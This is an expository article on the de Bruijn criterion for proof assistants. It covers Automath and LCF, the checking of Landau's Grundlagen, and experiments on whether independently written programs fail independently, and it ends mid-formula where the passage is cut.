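# The de Bruijn criterion: checking proofs with a small program independent of the one that found them

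## What the criterion requires, and why checking a proof is easier than finding one

The de Bruijn criterion is a standard for software that checks mathematical proofs. A proof assistant, a program that verifies mathematics people write in a formal language, meets the criterion when a small program can check its proofs without relying on whatever found them. The criterion is named after Nicolaas Govert de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who began the proof-checking project Automath in the late 1960s. His paper *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance* mentions Leibniz and Boole, who both hoped, before computers existed, to turn reasoning into something like algebra but lacked the means to get far with it.

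A proof assistant is a large program, and programs have bugs, so it could be wrong when it reports that a theorem holds. Färber (2021), in *Small, Fast, Concurrent Proof Checking for the lambda-Pi Calculus Modulo Rewriting*, concludes that many assistants are too complex and change too often to be worth inspecting in full by hand or verifying inside another assistant. Under the criterion, most of the assistant can stay uninspected if a short program checks its results. The length of recent proofs has made this more pressing. In November 2026 a researcher at the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with the help of an AI model. The proof is too long for any person to read through, at roughly 17 million lines of code according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

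### Formal proofs and the programs that handle them

An ordinary proof is meant to convince a trained reader, and it leaves out whatever its author expects that reader to fill in. *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, by Barendregt and Wiedijk, says that when a student asks whether a step is allowed, the teacher usually answers that it is if it convinces them both. A formal proof does not depend on that judgement, because its language has an exact grammar and each step must match one rule from a fixed and fairly short list. A program can therefore check each step by comparing patterns of symbols.

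The generator is whatever produces the proof. A person can type every step, but more often they type short commands and tactics fill in the rest. Tactics are small programs inside the proof assistant, each of which works out the details of one kind of move. The generator can also be an automatic solver or an AI model. The checker is the program that accepts or rejects the finished proof. Many proof assistants contain their own checker, called the kernel, and the correctness of the whole assistant depends on it. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, by the developer ammkrn, describes the kernel of Lean, a proof assistant popular with mathematicians, as the least machinery that can build and check expressions in Lean's logical language.

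Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, distinguishes two senses of "proof". The proof document is the script that the user types, including tactic commands. The proof object is the complete low-level record of the proof, in terms of the logic's own rules. A checker in de Bruijn's sense ignores the script and reads the proof object, which helps because scripts can be close to unreadable. Barendregt and Wiedijk print a script for the theorem that the limit of a sum is the sum of the limits, written in the language of the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq). They doubt that even a Coq specialist could follow it without a computer.

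The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for an accepted proof to be trustworthy. The worst fault it can have is a soundness bug, an error that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement.

### The definition and its two readings

Barendregt and Wiedijk published the usual wording of the criterion in 2005. A proof assistant satisfies it if it offers "the possibility of independent checking by a small program". They argue that although a proof object may fill several megabytes, the program that verifies it only has to check that each step obeys one of a small number of rules. That program can therefore be short enough for a mathematician or logician to inspect. Anyone who still doubts the result can run a checker of their own choice.

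The definition sets no limit on the checker's size. Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof* puts the kernel of the proof assistant HOL Light at fewer than 500 lines, few enough for people to check by hand. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes a teaching prover for arithmetic whose checker has 234 lines. Lean's kernel does more, because it must also handle user-defined data types and decide when two expressions compute to the same thing. In ammkrn's estimate, writing a replacement for it takes more than an afternoon but is well within an amateur's ability.

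People use the phrase "de Bruijn criterion" in two senses. In the small-kernel sense, one small component inside the assistant must decide what counts as a theorem. A definition by the computer scientist Adam Chlipala, quoted by ammkrn, emphasizes this sense. It requires the assistant to express its proofs in a small core language and lets the search for them be as complicated as anyone likes, while the user relies on a relatively small kernel to check the result. In the separate-checker sense, which Paulson uses, the assistant must also produce a proof object that a different program can check later. Paulson points out that whoever writes that program may distrust the supplied proof absolutely and need trust only the program and the logic. An assistant whose kernel checks each step and then discards it fails this stricter test, however small the kernel, because a sceptic receives nothing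 to re-check.

The choice of reading changes what a user has to trust. If a Lean user writes a proof to an export file, a plain data file that a separate checker reads, the user no longer has to trust the tactics or the rest of Lean, as ammkrn explains. A user who never exports the proof still trusts parts of Lean outside the kernel, such as the parser that reads the source text. Small kernels are valuable on either reading, but only the separate-checker reading requires the proof to be checked outside the software that produced it.

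The criterion is different from the de Bruijn factor, which measures how much longer a formal proof is than an informal one. Barendregt and Wiedijk estimate this factor at about four.

### Factoring 8051

A short program can judge the output of a long one because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. For example, to write 8051 as a product of two smaller whole numbers, one can try dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2. The first 22 primes fail, and the next, 83, divides it exactly. Checking the answer takes one multiplication: 83 × 97 = 8300 − 249 = 8051.

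Somebody might skip the search by noticing that 8051 is 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Somebody else might guess the factors or copy them from an unreliable website. Multiplying 83 by 97 checks the answer in the same way however the factors were found. A certificate is data that comes with an answer and makes it easy to check. The pair 83 and 97 is a certificate in this example, and a proof object is a certificate for a theorem.

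A certificate establishes only what the check tests. Multiplying 83 by 97 shows that 8051 is composite, but not whether 83 and 97 are prime. A failed check does not prove the opposite claim. If someone offers 87 and 93 as factors of 8051, the checker should reject them because their product is 8091, but 8051 is still composite. Likewise, a theorem may be true even if a proof checker rejects a proof of it.

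The gap between finding and checking is wider for formal proofs than for factors. A search for factors must end because there are only so many candidates. Provability, however, is undecidable, as Barendregt and Wiedijk note, which means that no program can always determine whether an arbitrary mathematical statement has a proof. Whether a given formal text proves a given statement is decidable, so a suitable program can always answer yes or no, though not always quickly. Färber mentions proof files of several gigabytes that take considerable time to verify. His checker also handles computation rules that users add, and it is guaranteed to finish only if those rules are well behaved, which requires, among other things, that every computation under them ends.

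### A whole proof, checked line by line

The same contrast shows up inside an actual proof checker. Lean and Coq both treat a statement as a type and a proof as a term, a piece of program text that has that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Write A → B for "A implies B", and t : A for "t is a proof of A". Let Γ, the context, be the list of assumptions currently in force, and read Γ ⊢ t : A as "under the assumptions Γ, t is a proof of A". Finally, λx : A. t is the function that takes x, a proof of A, and returns t. Three rules are then enough for reasoning about implication:

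- Variable: if x : A is in Γ, then Γ ⊢ x : A.
- Function: if Γ, x : A ⊢ t : B, then Γ ⊢ (λx : A. t) : A → B.
- Application: if Γ ⊢ f : A → B and Γ ⊢ a : A, then Γ ⊢ f a : B.

The variable rule permits the use of an assumption. The function rule proves an implication by assuming its left side and proving its right side. The application rule derives B from "A implies B" and A. Barendregt and Wiedijk list the same three among the rules of ordinary logic, but without the proof terms.

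Now let the statement be A → (B → A), which means that if A holds, then B implies A. A generator submits the term λx : A. λy : B. x, a function that takes a proof of A, then a proof of B, and returns the proof of A. The checker works through the term from the outside inward.

| Step | Context | Term | Required type | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | λx : A. λy : B. x | A → (B → A) | Function rule: the input types agree (A and A), so add x : A to the context and check the body |
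| 2 | x : A | λy : B. x | B → A | Function rule: the input types agree (B and B), so add y : B and check the body |
| 3 | x : A, y : B | x | A | Variable rule: the context lists x : A, which is the required type |

Nothing remains to check, so the checker accepts the proof. It used no information about what A and B mean or why anyone would think the statement true.

If the term submitted for the same statement is instead λx : A. λy : B. y, which differs by one letter, steps 1 and 2 go through as before. At step 3 the term is y and the required type is still A, but the context lists y : B. The types differ, so the checker rejects the proof, even though it correctly proves a different statement, A → (B → B).

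The checker also rejects λx : A. λy : B. x y, which breaks the application rule. The term applies x to y, and the rule allows this only if x proves an implication. In the context, x has type A, and A could be any statement. The checker accepts λf : A → B. λx : A. f x, because f proves the implication A → B and x proves its left side, A. This term proves (A → B) → (A → B).

A working system needs more rules than this, but not many. The calculus in Färber's checker lets the output type of a function depend on its input, which is how it expresses "for every". It also has a conversion rule, which treats two types as the same if computing them leads to a common form. His worked example, a proof that every proposition implies itself, is a function with two inputs, much like the one above.

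The term λx : A. λy : B. x is far shorter than the table that checks it. According to a 2016 post on the blog Mathematics and Computation, Coq's stored data likewise amounts to instructions from which the checker can easily rebuild the derivation, and the derivation exists only as the steps the checker goes through. Little is lost by not storing the derivation, since anyone who wants to go through it again can rerun the checker.

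### What a faulty generator can do, and what remains to trust

Suppose the generator is bad. It might be a tactic with a bug, an AI model that invents steps, or a person who wants to deceive. If every step of what it submits matches a rule, the statement really does follow from the axioms, whatever confusion produced the proof. If some step matches no rule, a correct checker rejects the proof. So a fault in the generator can waste time or leave a true theorem unproved, but it cannot by itself get a falsehood accepted. For that the checker has to fail too, and on that very proof. (How unlikely such a coincidence is depends on how the two programs came about.)

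The argument requires the checker to make the final decision, and in real software it sometimes does not. Peano Lab's documentation describes a case from 2026 in which an audit of a sibling program, Lambda Lab, found four defects that together let it announce a completed proof of Peirce's law, ((A → B) → A) → A. The law holds in classical logic, but it cannot be proved from the three rules above. Lambda Lab had treated its tactic layer's report of success as final, and the repair added a check at the end. Peano Lab applied the same lesson. It keeps the user's original statement where tactics cannot change it and passes that statement to the checker, so that a buggy tactic cannot substitute an easier goal. Its tests include a forged state in which 0 = 1 appears to have no goals left to prove, which is a more informative test of the checker than any number of correct proofs would be.

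The remaining trusted base consists of the checker, the logic with its axioms, and the formal statement. The formal statement is the theorem as written in the proof assistant's language, together with every definition it relies on. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, by Appel, Michael and colleagues, gives the same list for proofs about machine code, where the formal statement defines what it means for a program to be safe.

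Trusting the checker includes trusting the compiler, operating system and hardware underneath it. Even a checker of a few hundred lines can contain a soundness bug. Peano Lab singles out substitution, the operation of replacing a variable with an expression. In arithmetic, for every x there is some y different from x. Carelessly replacing x with y gives the false statement that some y is different from y, because the phrase "there is some y" now also applies to the y that replaced x. A checker that made this mistake while applying a legitimate rule could derive a false statement from a true one.

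A flawless checker does not protect against a bad axiom, so the logic and its axioms need separate scrutiny. Lean's language reference demonstrates this by assuming a false statement as an axiom and deriving 2 = 5 from it in a one-line theorem. The kernel correctly accepts the derivation, which follows the rules. Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the others, but it can print the axioms a theorem depends on. The reference names three that users may regard as standard, so readers can concentrate on checking any others.

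A checker establishes only that a proof proves the statement as written. Suppose a user wants A → (B → A) but types A → (B → B) by mistake. The term rejected above now passes, and re-checking it will not reveal the mistake. Paulson thinks this danger is smaller in pure mathematics, where the definitions mostly exist before anyone formalises them, than in work on real systems. He particularly criticises computer security, where he says researchers have often used dubious models that favour the result they want.

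## Automath and LCF, two ways to keep the trusted part small (1967–1980s)

Two systems from the late 1960s and the 1970s set the pattern for most later proof assistants. Automath, de Bruijn's project in Eindhoven, kept every proof as a text for a separate program to check. LCF, which Robin Milner began at Stanford and continued in Edinburgh, discarded each proof after carrying it out and relied on a programming language to prevent anyone from creating a theorem without proving it. *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath* (Geuvers and Nederpelt, 2022) traces HOL Light and Isabelle back to LCF. Coq and Lean use type theories closer to Automath's.

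### What de Bruijn wanted

De Bruijn was an established mathematician with little interest in the philosophy of his subject. *N.G. de Bruijn (1918–2012) and his Road to Automath* (Dechesne and Nederpelt, 2012) describes an experience that pushed him towards a formal language. He and a doctoral student were trying to remove the axiom of choice from a proof about Banach algebras, and one lemma was very hard to picture. De Bruijn wrote the known facts as logical formulas in one corner of a sheet of paper of about half a square metre, wrote the goal in the opposite corner, and worked from both ends. The shapes of the formulas suggested almost every step. He closed the gap without needing to understand the concepts involved, and concluded that a computer could help with such work.

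De Bruijn wanted a language in which people could write any piece of mathematics, line by line and close to their usual style, so that a computer could check the reasoning by checking the grammar. People would still have to find the proofs. At a conference in Versailles in 1968, he noticed that most other researchers wanted programs that generated proofs, and those programs needed narrower languages. The criterion later named after him rests on his intuition, also reported by Dechesne and Nederpelt, that it would be fundamentally easier to establish that a simple checking program was correct than to establish that the proofs it verified were correct.

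Automath has two start dates because de Bruijn built it in two stages. In 1967 he designed PAL, the Primitive Automatic Language, which had definitions and nested assumptions but no general notion of a function. In 1968 he added functions, creating the first full Automath language, later called AUT-68.

### A book of lines

An Automath text, called a book, is a list of lines, each of which may use only what earlier lines have introduced. Geuvers and Nederpelt distinguish three kinds of line. An assumption line introduces a variable, as in "let A be a proposition". A definition line gives a name to an expression. A primitive line introduces something without defining it, and is used for axioms. A theorem is written as a definition line that gives a name to its proof.

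This works because Automath, like Lean and Coq today, treats propositions as types and proofs as terms. De Bruijn thought he had taken the idea from the logician Arend Heyting's account of implication.

The following seven lines come from the opening of the largest Automath book, a translation by L.S. van Benthem Jutting. They prove that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.

```
  * A     := ---            ; PROP
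A * B     := ---            ; PROP
B * IMP   := [X,A]B         ; PROP
B * C     := ---            ; PROP
C * I     := ---            ; IMP(A,B)
I * J     := ---            ; IMP(B,C)
J * TRIMP := [X,A]<<X>I>J   ; IMP(A,C)
```

The line introduces the name after the asterisk. The name's content follows the `:=`, and its type follows the semicolon. If the line only introduces a variable, a row of dashes replaces the content. The letter before the asterisk gives the context by naming its last variable. The context also includes every variable that one depended on, so `J` stands for the list A, B, C, I, J.

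In Automath, `[X,A]` denotes a function whose input X has type A, and `<X>I` denotes the function I applied to X. The third line therefore defines "A implies B" as the type of functions that turn proofs of A into proofs of B. The fifth and sixth lines assume a proof I of "A implies B" and a proof J of "B implies C". The last line contains the theorem.

To check that line, the program computes the type of `[X,A]<<X>I>J` and compares it with the declared type, `IMP(A,C)`. X is a proof of A. By the definition of `IMP`, I turns proofs of A into proofs of B, so `<X>I` proves B. J turns that into a proof of C. The whole expression is a function from proofs of A to proofs of C, which is the same type as `IMP(A,C)` by the definition of `IMP`, so the line passes. If the author had written `[X,A]<<X>J>I`, the program would have rejected it, because J applies only to proofs of B and X is a proof of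 A.

Most of the computing goes into deciding whether two types that look different are equal after their definitions are unfolded. The order of the steps can greatly affect how long this takes, so the Automath group let an operator steer the program from a terminal. At certain points the operator chose between unfolding a definition and going on without the equality in question, but a bad choice could not make the program accept an invalid line.

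### Translating Landau

In 1968 the group decided to test the language by translating a complete book, Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis* ("Foundations of Analysis"). The book starts from the natural numbers and constructs the fractions, the real numbers and the complex numbers. In *Checking Landau's "Grundlagen" in the Automath System* (1979), van Benthem Jutting explains that the book was suitable because it presupposes no other theory and keeps a fairly constant level of detail. He translated the first chapter into AUT-68, then started again in a richer dialect, AUT-QE. I. Zandleven wrote the checking program to de Bruijn's design.

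The last page passed in September 1975. On 18 October a Burroughs B6700 computer checked all 13,433 lines in a two-hour session, including 42 minutes of verification. The program unfolded definitions 20,063 times and applied functions to arguments 6,014 times.

De Bruijn had claimed that a formal text would be longer than the original by a constant factor. If the factor rose as the mathematics became more advanced, stored proofs would soon be too long to handle. *NG de Bruijn and AUTOMATH* (Paulson, 2021) traces the de Bruijn factor to this translation. Van Benthem Jutting counted the stored expressions for each German word and found 3.8 in the first chapter, then 5.3, 5.7, 6.4 and 5.5. He suggests that the fourth chapter has the highest ratio because it contains complicated definitions by cases. The ratio fell in the fifth chapter, but five chapters of one unusually careful book are not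 enough to show that the factor is constant.

Memory was a more immediate problem. The program and the coded text together took more than 6,000 kilobytes, so the group ran the checks at night to avoid holding up other users. After each chapter passed, they also shortened the book by deleting that chapter's proofs and turning its theorems into primitive lines, as though they were axioms. Only the final run used the complete text.

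Even after that run the result was not certain, because the checker had a flaw. To decide whether `[x,A]B` and `[y,C]D` were equal, it compared A with C, and then B with the result of replacing y by x in D. This goes wrong if D already contains an x from somewhere else. For example, `[x,A]x` returns its input, while `[y,A]x` ignores its input and returns some fixed x, but the checker would treat them as the same function. The programmer had given every bound variable in the input its own code and assumed that this would prevent such clashes. D.T. van Daalen, another member of the project, showed that they could still arise during computation, and that a second clash could occur when the program applied functions. Van Benthem Jutting adds that the group wrote the program before anyone had a satisfactory definition of AUT-QE, so it followed the programmer's informal idea of the language.

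Because the text was still available, the group could check it again. Zandleven and A. Kornaat wrote an entirely new program that used no names for bound variables, which made these clashes impossible. In April 1977 it accepted the whole book after about 81 minutes of verification. Van Benthem Jutting did not regard the text as mechanically established until then. The two programs were not wholly independent, since Zandleven worked on both.

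The size of these checkers is unclear. Dechesne and Nederpelt contrast about 500 pages of Automath text with a verifying program of "only a few pages", but Geuvers and Nederpelt call Zandleven's program large.

### A third checker, twenty years later

In 1992 van Benthem Jutting gave the Dutch computer scientist Freek Wiedijk floppy disks holding the Landau translation. The files had lost pieces as they moved from computer to computer over the years. In *A Nice and Accurate Checker for the Mathematical Language Automath* (1997), Wiedijk counts 15 damaged places with 534 missing bytes. He repaired them from old printouts, but he could not test the repairs with either of the 1970s checkers because both were written in a programming language that had gone out of use. So he wrote his own checker in C.

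The new checker found no typing errors in his repairs, but it found one damaged place he had missed. After he fixed it, the text passed. The check took 171 seconds on a Macintosh with a 20 MHz processor. The text had 11,207 lines, fewer than in 1975 because van Benthem Jutting had translated one chapter twice and Wiedijk used only one version. Only 32 of the lines are primitive, and a reader can find everything the book assumes in them.

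Wiedijk's program shared no author with the earlier two and handled bound variables in a third way, by giving them fresh names each time it built an expression, so it was unlikely to repeat the 1975 mistake. However, the Automath documents left some questions about names unclear, such as which x a line refers to when an assumption and a definition both use that name. Wiedijk's first interpretation made the checker reject parts of the translation, and he spent considerable effort revising that interpretation until the text passed. The agreement between his checker and the older ones is therefore weak evidence about the meaning of names, but much stronger evidence about the rules of inference, which he did not have to adjust in this way.

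A proof object can therefore outlast the software that first checked it. Wiedijk thinks this depends on the logic being simple. He found Automath quite easy to reimplement, but thought it almost unthinkable to reimplement the Boyer–Moore theorem prover, a more complicated system from the same period.

### Milner's protected type of theorems

Milner's first system was Stanford LCF, short for Logic for Computable Functions, a logic for reasoning about programs. It stored its proofs, and by 1972 they were filling the available memory. Paulson recounts that the PDP-10 computer at the Stanford AI Lab served dozens of researchers and could address little more than one megabyte. The coded Landau text alone would have needed about six times that much.

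For the successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep the theorems and drop the proofs. Michael Gordon, who worked on the system, compares this to lecturing with a small blackboard, where the lecturer rubs out the early parts of a proof to make room for the later ones. (Paulson quotes the passage.)

Without a stored proof, a system needs another way to tell a theorem from a formula merely labelled as one. Milner made theorems an abstract data type, which means that only a fixed set of functions can create them. These functions implement the axioms and inference rules of the logic. ML, the programming language his group designed for writing proof procedures, prevents any other code from creating a theorem.

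A kernel for implication alone is enough to show the method. It needs one function for each of the three rules given earlier, now without proof terms (Γ and Δ are lists of assumptions):

- ASSUME takes a formula A and returns the theorem A ⊢ A.
- MP takes two theorems, Γ ⊢ A → B and Δ ⊢ A. It tests that the second proves the left side of the first, and returns Γ, Δ ⊢ B.
- DISCH takes a formula A and a theorem Γ ⊢ B. It removes A from the assumptions and returns the theorem A → B under those that remain.

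A program outside the kernel can call these functions, store the theorems they return and pass them around. If it constructs a theorem in any other way, ML's type checker rejects it before it runs. Every theorem therefore comes from a chain of calls to the three functions, so it has a proof, even though the proof is not kept.

Users can combine the kernel's functions into their own rules, called derived rules. For example, to chain implications as the Automath fragment did, a user can write a function, CHAIN, that takes two theorems, th1 (⊢ A → B) and th2 (⊢ B → C). CHAIN makes four calls to the kernel.

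| Step | Call | Theorem returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ASSUME A | A ⊢ A |
| 2 | MP applied to th1 and step 1 | A ⊢ B |
| 3 | MP applied to th2 and step 2 | A ⊢ C |
| 4 | DISCH applied to A and step 3 | ⊢ A → C |

CHAIN returns the last theorem, and the computer can reuse the memory that held the other three. The argument is the same as in Automath, with step 2 corresponding to `<X>I`, step 3 to `<<X>I>J`, and step 4 to the `[X,A]` in front. Automath stores the expression, whereas LCF carries out the steps and keeps only the conclusion.

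CHAIN does not need to be trusted, because a mistake in it cannot produce a false theorem. If the programmer confuses th1 with th2 in step 2, the formulas do not match and MP returns nothing. If step 4 discharges B instead of A, the result is A ⊢ B → C, which is correct but useless here. Mistakes in tactics, which Edinburgh LCF also introduced, cannot produce false theorems either. A tactic works backwards, splitting a goal into smaller goals, and supplies a function like CHAIN to build the final theorem once the user has proved the smaller goals.

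The two systems use types differently. In Automath each proposition is its own type, so checking types amounts to checking the proof. LCF has a single type for all theorems, so ML's type checker cannot tell one theorem from another. The kernel's functions instead compare the formulas while the program runs. Paulson insists that LCF's abstract type has nothing to do with treating propositions as types. He also calls LCF an alternative to the de Bruijn criterion, not an implementation of it.

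### Memory, re-checking and the compiler

LCF uses less memory, and Paulson argues that this still matters even though computers now have more of it. In 2022, working on a machine with 32 gigabytes, he wrote that proofs had grown as fast as memory and that it was still easy to run out. Users of Coq, which unlike LCF builds proof objects, have many tricks for keeping them small. Paulson would rather use the memory to find proofs, and runs six search programs alongside his proof assistant, Isabelle.

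Automath proofs are easier to re-check later. An LCF user can save the script that produced a theorem and rerun it, which is worth doing after someone fixes a bug in the kernel. But the script works only with the tactics and libraries it was written for. To repeat the check with separate software, an outsider would have to rebuild those too, and perhaps ML as well. For Automath, Wiedijk had to write only a parser and a checker for a small language.

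LCF also depends more on its programming language than Automath does. Every checker depends on its compiler, but in LCF the language also has to keep the author's code away from the kernel's private data, because both run in the same program. A gap in ML's type system, or a compiler bug that breaks this restriction, could let a tactic create a theorem without any inference. An Automath book is only data for the checker to read, so someone who distrusts one compiler can write a checker in another language, as Wiedijk did, and leave the book unchanged. Researchers have since verified an ML compiler and kernels for HOL, a descendant of LCF, which makes the dependence on the language less of a risk for LCF systems.

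### Paulson's third approach and the case for recording proofs

Paulson, who helped develop Isabelle, believes LCF already guarantees that the rules of the logic are always applied correctly. He compares the kernel to the core of an operating system, the only part allowed to perform unsafe operations. So he does not accept that systems without proof objects are second-rate, and he complains that supporters of the de Bruijn criterion display "a feeling of moral superiority".

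Paulson himself proposes making proof scripts legible, with a visible structure and the intermediate claims written out. Sceptical mathematicians, he argues, want assurance that does not depend on computers. An abstract data type means nothing to them, and an independent checker is "still a great heap of computer code". A readable proof can also reveal a wrong definition, because the steps will not follow the reasoning a reader expects. Neither a kernel nor a separate checker can do this, since both take the definitions as given. Paulson wants legible proofs in addition to a sound kernel. Length limits this approach, because a patient reader could get through a text the size of the Landau translation but not millions of lines.

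Paulson concedes that even when a proof is legible, an LCF system produces no certificate for an outsider to check, so a sceptic has to trust the kernel. How much this matters depends on who the sceptic is. Paulson imagines a contractor who is paid to deliver a verified operating system, cuts corners in the verification and hides it, perhaps by tampering with how the software displays formulas. Designing proof assistants to guard against such people seems paranoid to him, but a buyer who has never met the contractor can reasonably distrust the proof.

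An LCF system can meet the objection by recording its proofs. Each kernel function then also records the rule it applied and the theorems it used. For CHAIN the record has four entries: assume A; apply MP to th1 and entry 1; apply MP to th2 and entry 2; discharge A from entry 3. An outsider can replay these with a short program in any language. The recording code is then part of the generator and doesn't need to be trusted.

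Recording a proof takes up the storage that Milner set out to save, although the record can go to disk instead of occupying memory while the proof runs. The record must also start from the axioms. The four entries for CHAIN establish A → C only if th1 and th2 have records of their own, so a user who starts recording halfway through a development gives the outsider a proof with unproved premises.

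## Whether independently written programs fail independently (1977–1989)

By 1997 three separate programs had accepted the Landau translation, and the first of them had a flaw in how it compared functions. How much assurance the other two added depends on whether they would have failed on the same inputs. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one invalid proof in a thousand. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept about one in a million, but if they make exactly the same mistakes, the second checker adds nothing. From the late 1970s, researchers working on software for aircraft, railways and reactors used experiments and probability theory to study whether separately written programs fail on the same inputs.

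### N-version programming

In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification. The system runs all N versions on each input and usually takes the majority's answer if the outputs differ. Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA, and L. Chen described the method in 1977. The idea came from hardware, where a machine with three copies of a part can keep working after one copy wears out. Three copies of a program would all contain the same bugs, so the teams have to write different programs. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, adds rules that isolate the teams and requirements that encourage different designs.

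Engineers hoped that programmers who never spoke to each other would make different mistakes, and they soon relied on this. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention railway signals around Gothenburg and the Airbus A310, where two programs on different processors controlled the slats and flaps. They also report proposals to reduce testing by running two versions side by side and treating agreement as a sign that both were right. Someone had also suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

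The Gothenburg system is the closest of these to a set of proof checkers. It turned the signals red if its two programs gave different results, so both had to fail before it could show a dangerous signal. Likewise, a cautious user believes a proof only if every checker accepts it, so one correct checker is enough to stop an invalid proof. But the only wrong answer to an invalid proof is "accept", so if all the checkers are wrong, their answers agree and comparing them cannot expose the mistake.

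### Knight and Leveson's experiment

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, doubted that programs written separately would fail independently. They suspected that people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem, and in 1986 they published a test of the idea.

Nine students at Virginia and 18 at Irvine each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and also report 240 intermediate results. Another group had already used the problem in a study, so Knight and Leveson could remove ambiguities from the specification. They told the students not to discuss the work. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

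In the main trial, Knight and Leveson ran every program on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They counted a program as failing on an input if it crashed or any of its 241 results differed.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average was about 700 failures per million inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed.

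| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Suppose the programs fail independently, and let pᵢ be the failure rate of program i. The chance that no program fails on a given input, P₀, is the product of the terms (1 − pᵢ). The chance that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum of the terms P₀pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), so the chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the observed rates, the expected number of inputs on which two or more fail is about 127 in a million, with a standard deviation of about 11. Knight and Leveson calculated that the actual count was 100.51 standard deviations higher, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

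Some programs failed on the same inputs because their programmers had made the same mistake. One way to test whether three points lie on a line is to compute the angle at one of them, which should be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

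Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which two programs fail together because they share a design, code or a source, or because an input is equally hard for both. The students shared no code, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a shared classroom doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem may be hard for everyone. Another possibility is that compilers and tests catch individual slips but miss common misunderstandings.

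### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, objected that the experiment had not used N-version programming properly. They thought the problem was too small, the acceptance tests too few and the programming process too casual. In their view, a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

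In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that the UCLA group used the wrong measure. Because a voting system compares outputs, the group should have reported how often programs failed on the same input. Programs can do this without having identical faults. In the Virginia and Irvine programs, faults in apparently unrelated parts of the code often caused failures on the same inputs. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

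The best evidence in the reply comes from another experiment, in which a NASA-led group that included Kelly tested 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to UCLA's. The group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, so it is hard to blame the 1986 result on a careless process.

The complaint about scale is stronger. Students wrote the programs in all these experiments, and Knight and Leveson said their result might not extend to other problems. But small programs are the relevant case for proof checkers. The 27 launch programs had between 327 and 1,004 lines, and the smallest proof checkers have a few hundred.

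Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that majority votes among three of the experiment's 27 programs were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs. However, some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### Why separate work is not enough

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, two NASA researchers, had already worked out why programs might fail together even if the people who wrote them had no contact. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), they imagine the whole population of programs that people might write for a given specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of those programs that fail on x, so that harder inputs have a higher θ(x). Writing two versions separately then corresponds to drawing two programs independently at random from the population.

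First keep the input x fixed. Each version fails on it with probability θ(x), and the draws are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Now choose the input at random as well, and write E for the average over inputs. A single version fails with probability E[θ]. Two versions fail together with probability

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

This is the usual formula for the variance, rearranged. The first term, E[θ]², is the probability that two programs would both fail if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that can occur are equally hard. So when some of these inputs are harder than others, separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

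For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version fails on a hard input with probability 0.1, and no version fails on the others.

- One version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.
- Two versions fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001.
- Independence would give 0.001² = 0.000001.

The two versions fail together a hundred times as often as independence predicts. Once the first has failed, the chance that the second also fails rises from 0.001 to 0.1, because the first failure shows that the input is hard. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, makes the same point about two emergency cooling pumps. If one fails to start, conditions are probably bad for both. He also describes the β-factor, engineers' measure of the chance that when one channel fails, the others fail from the same cause. In the hardware data he cites, it ranges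 from 0.07 to 0.4, so the 0.1 in the example is not unusually pessimistic.

A third version in the example reduces the chance of a joint failure to 0.01 × 0.1³, or 0.00001. Each extra version cuts the risk tenfold, which is useful but far less than the thousandfold cut that independence would give. Eckhardt and Lee did a similar calculation for majority voting, with versions that each fail twice in 10,000 inputs. Five versions would bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but it took 17 with the spread of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assumed. They had to invent the spread because they had almost no data on how difficulty varies.

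If θ(x) equals 1 for some input x, adding more versions will not help with that input. A mistake in a shared specification can cause this, because every team may implement the mistake faithfully. The equivalent for proof checkers would be a wrongly stated rule in a document that all their developers follow.

### Making versions different on purpose

The 1985 model leaves differences between versions to chance. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions produced by deliberately different methods, which might mean different programming languages or different ways of testing. Let θ_A(x) be the chance that a program written by method A fails on x, and θ_B(x) the same for method B. One program of each kind will fail together with probability

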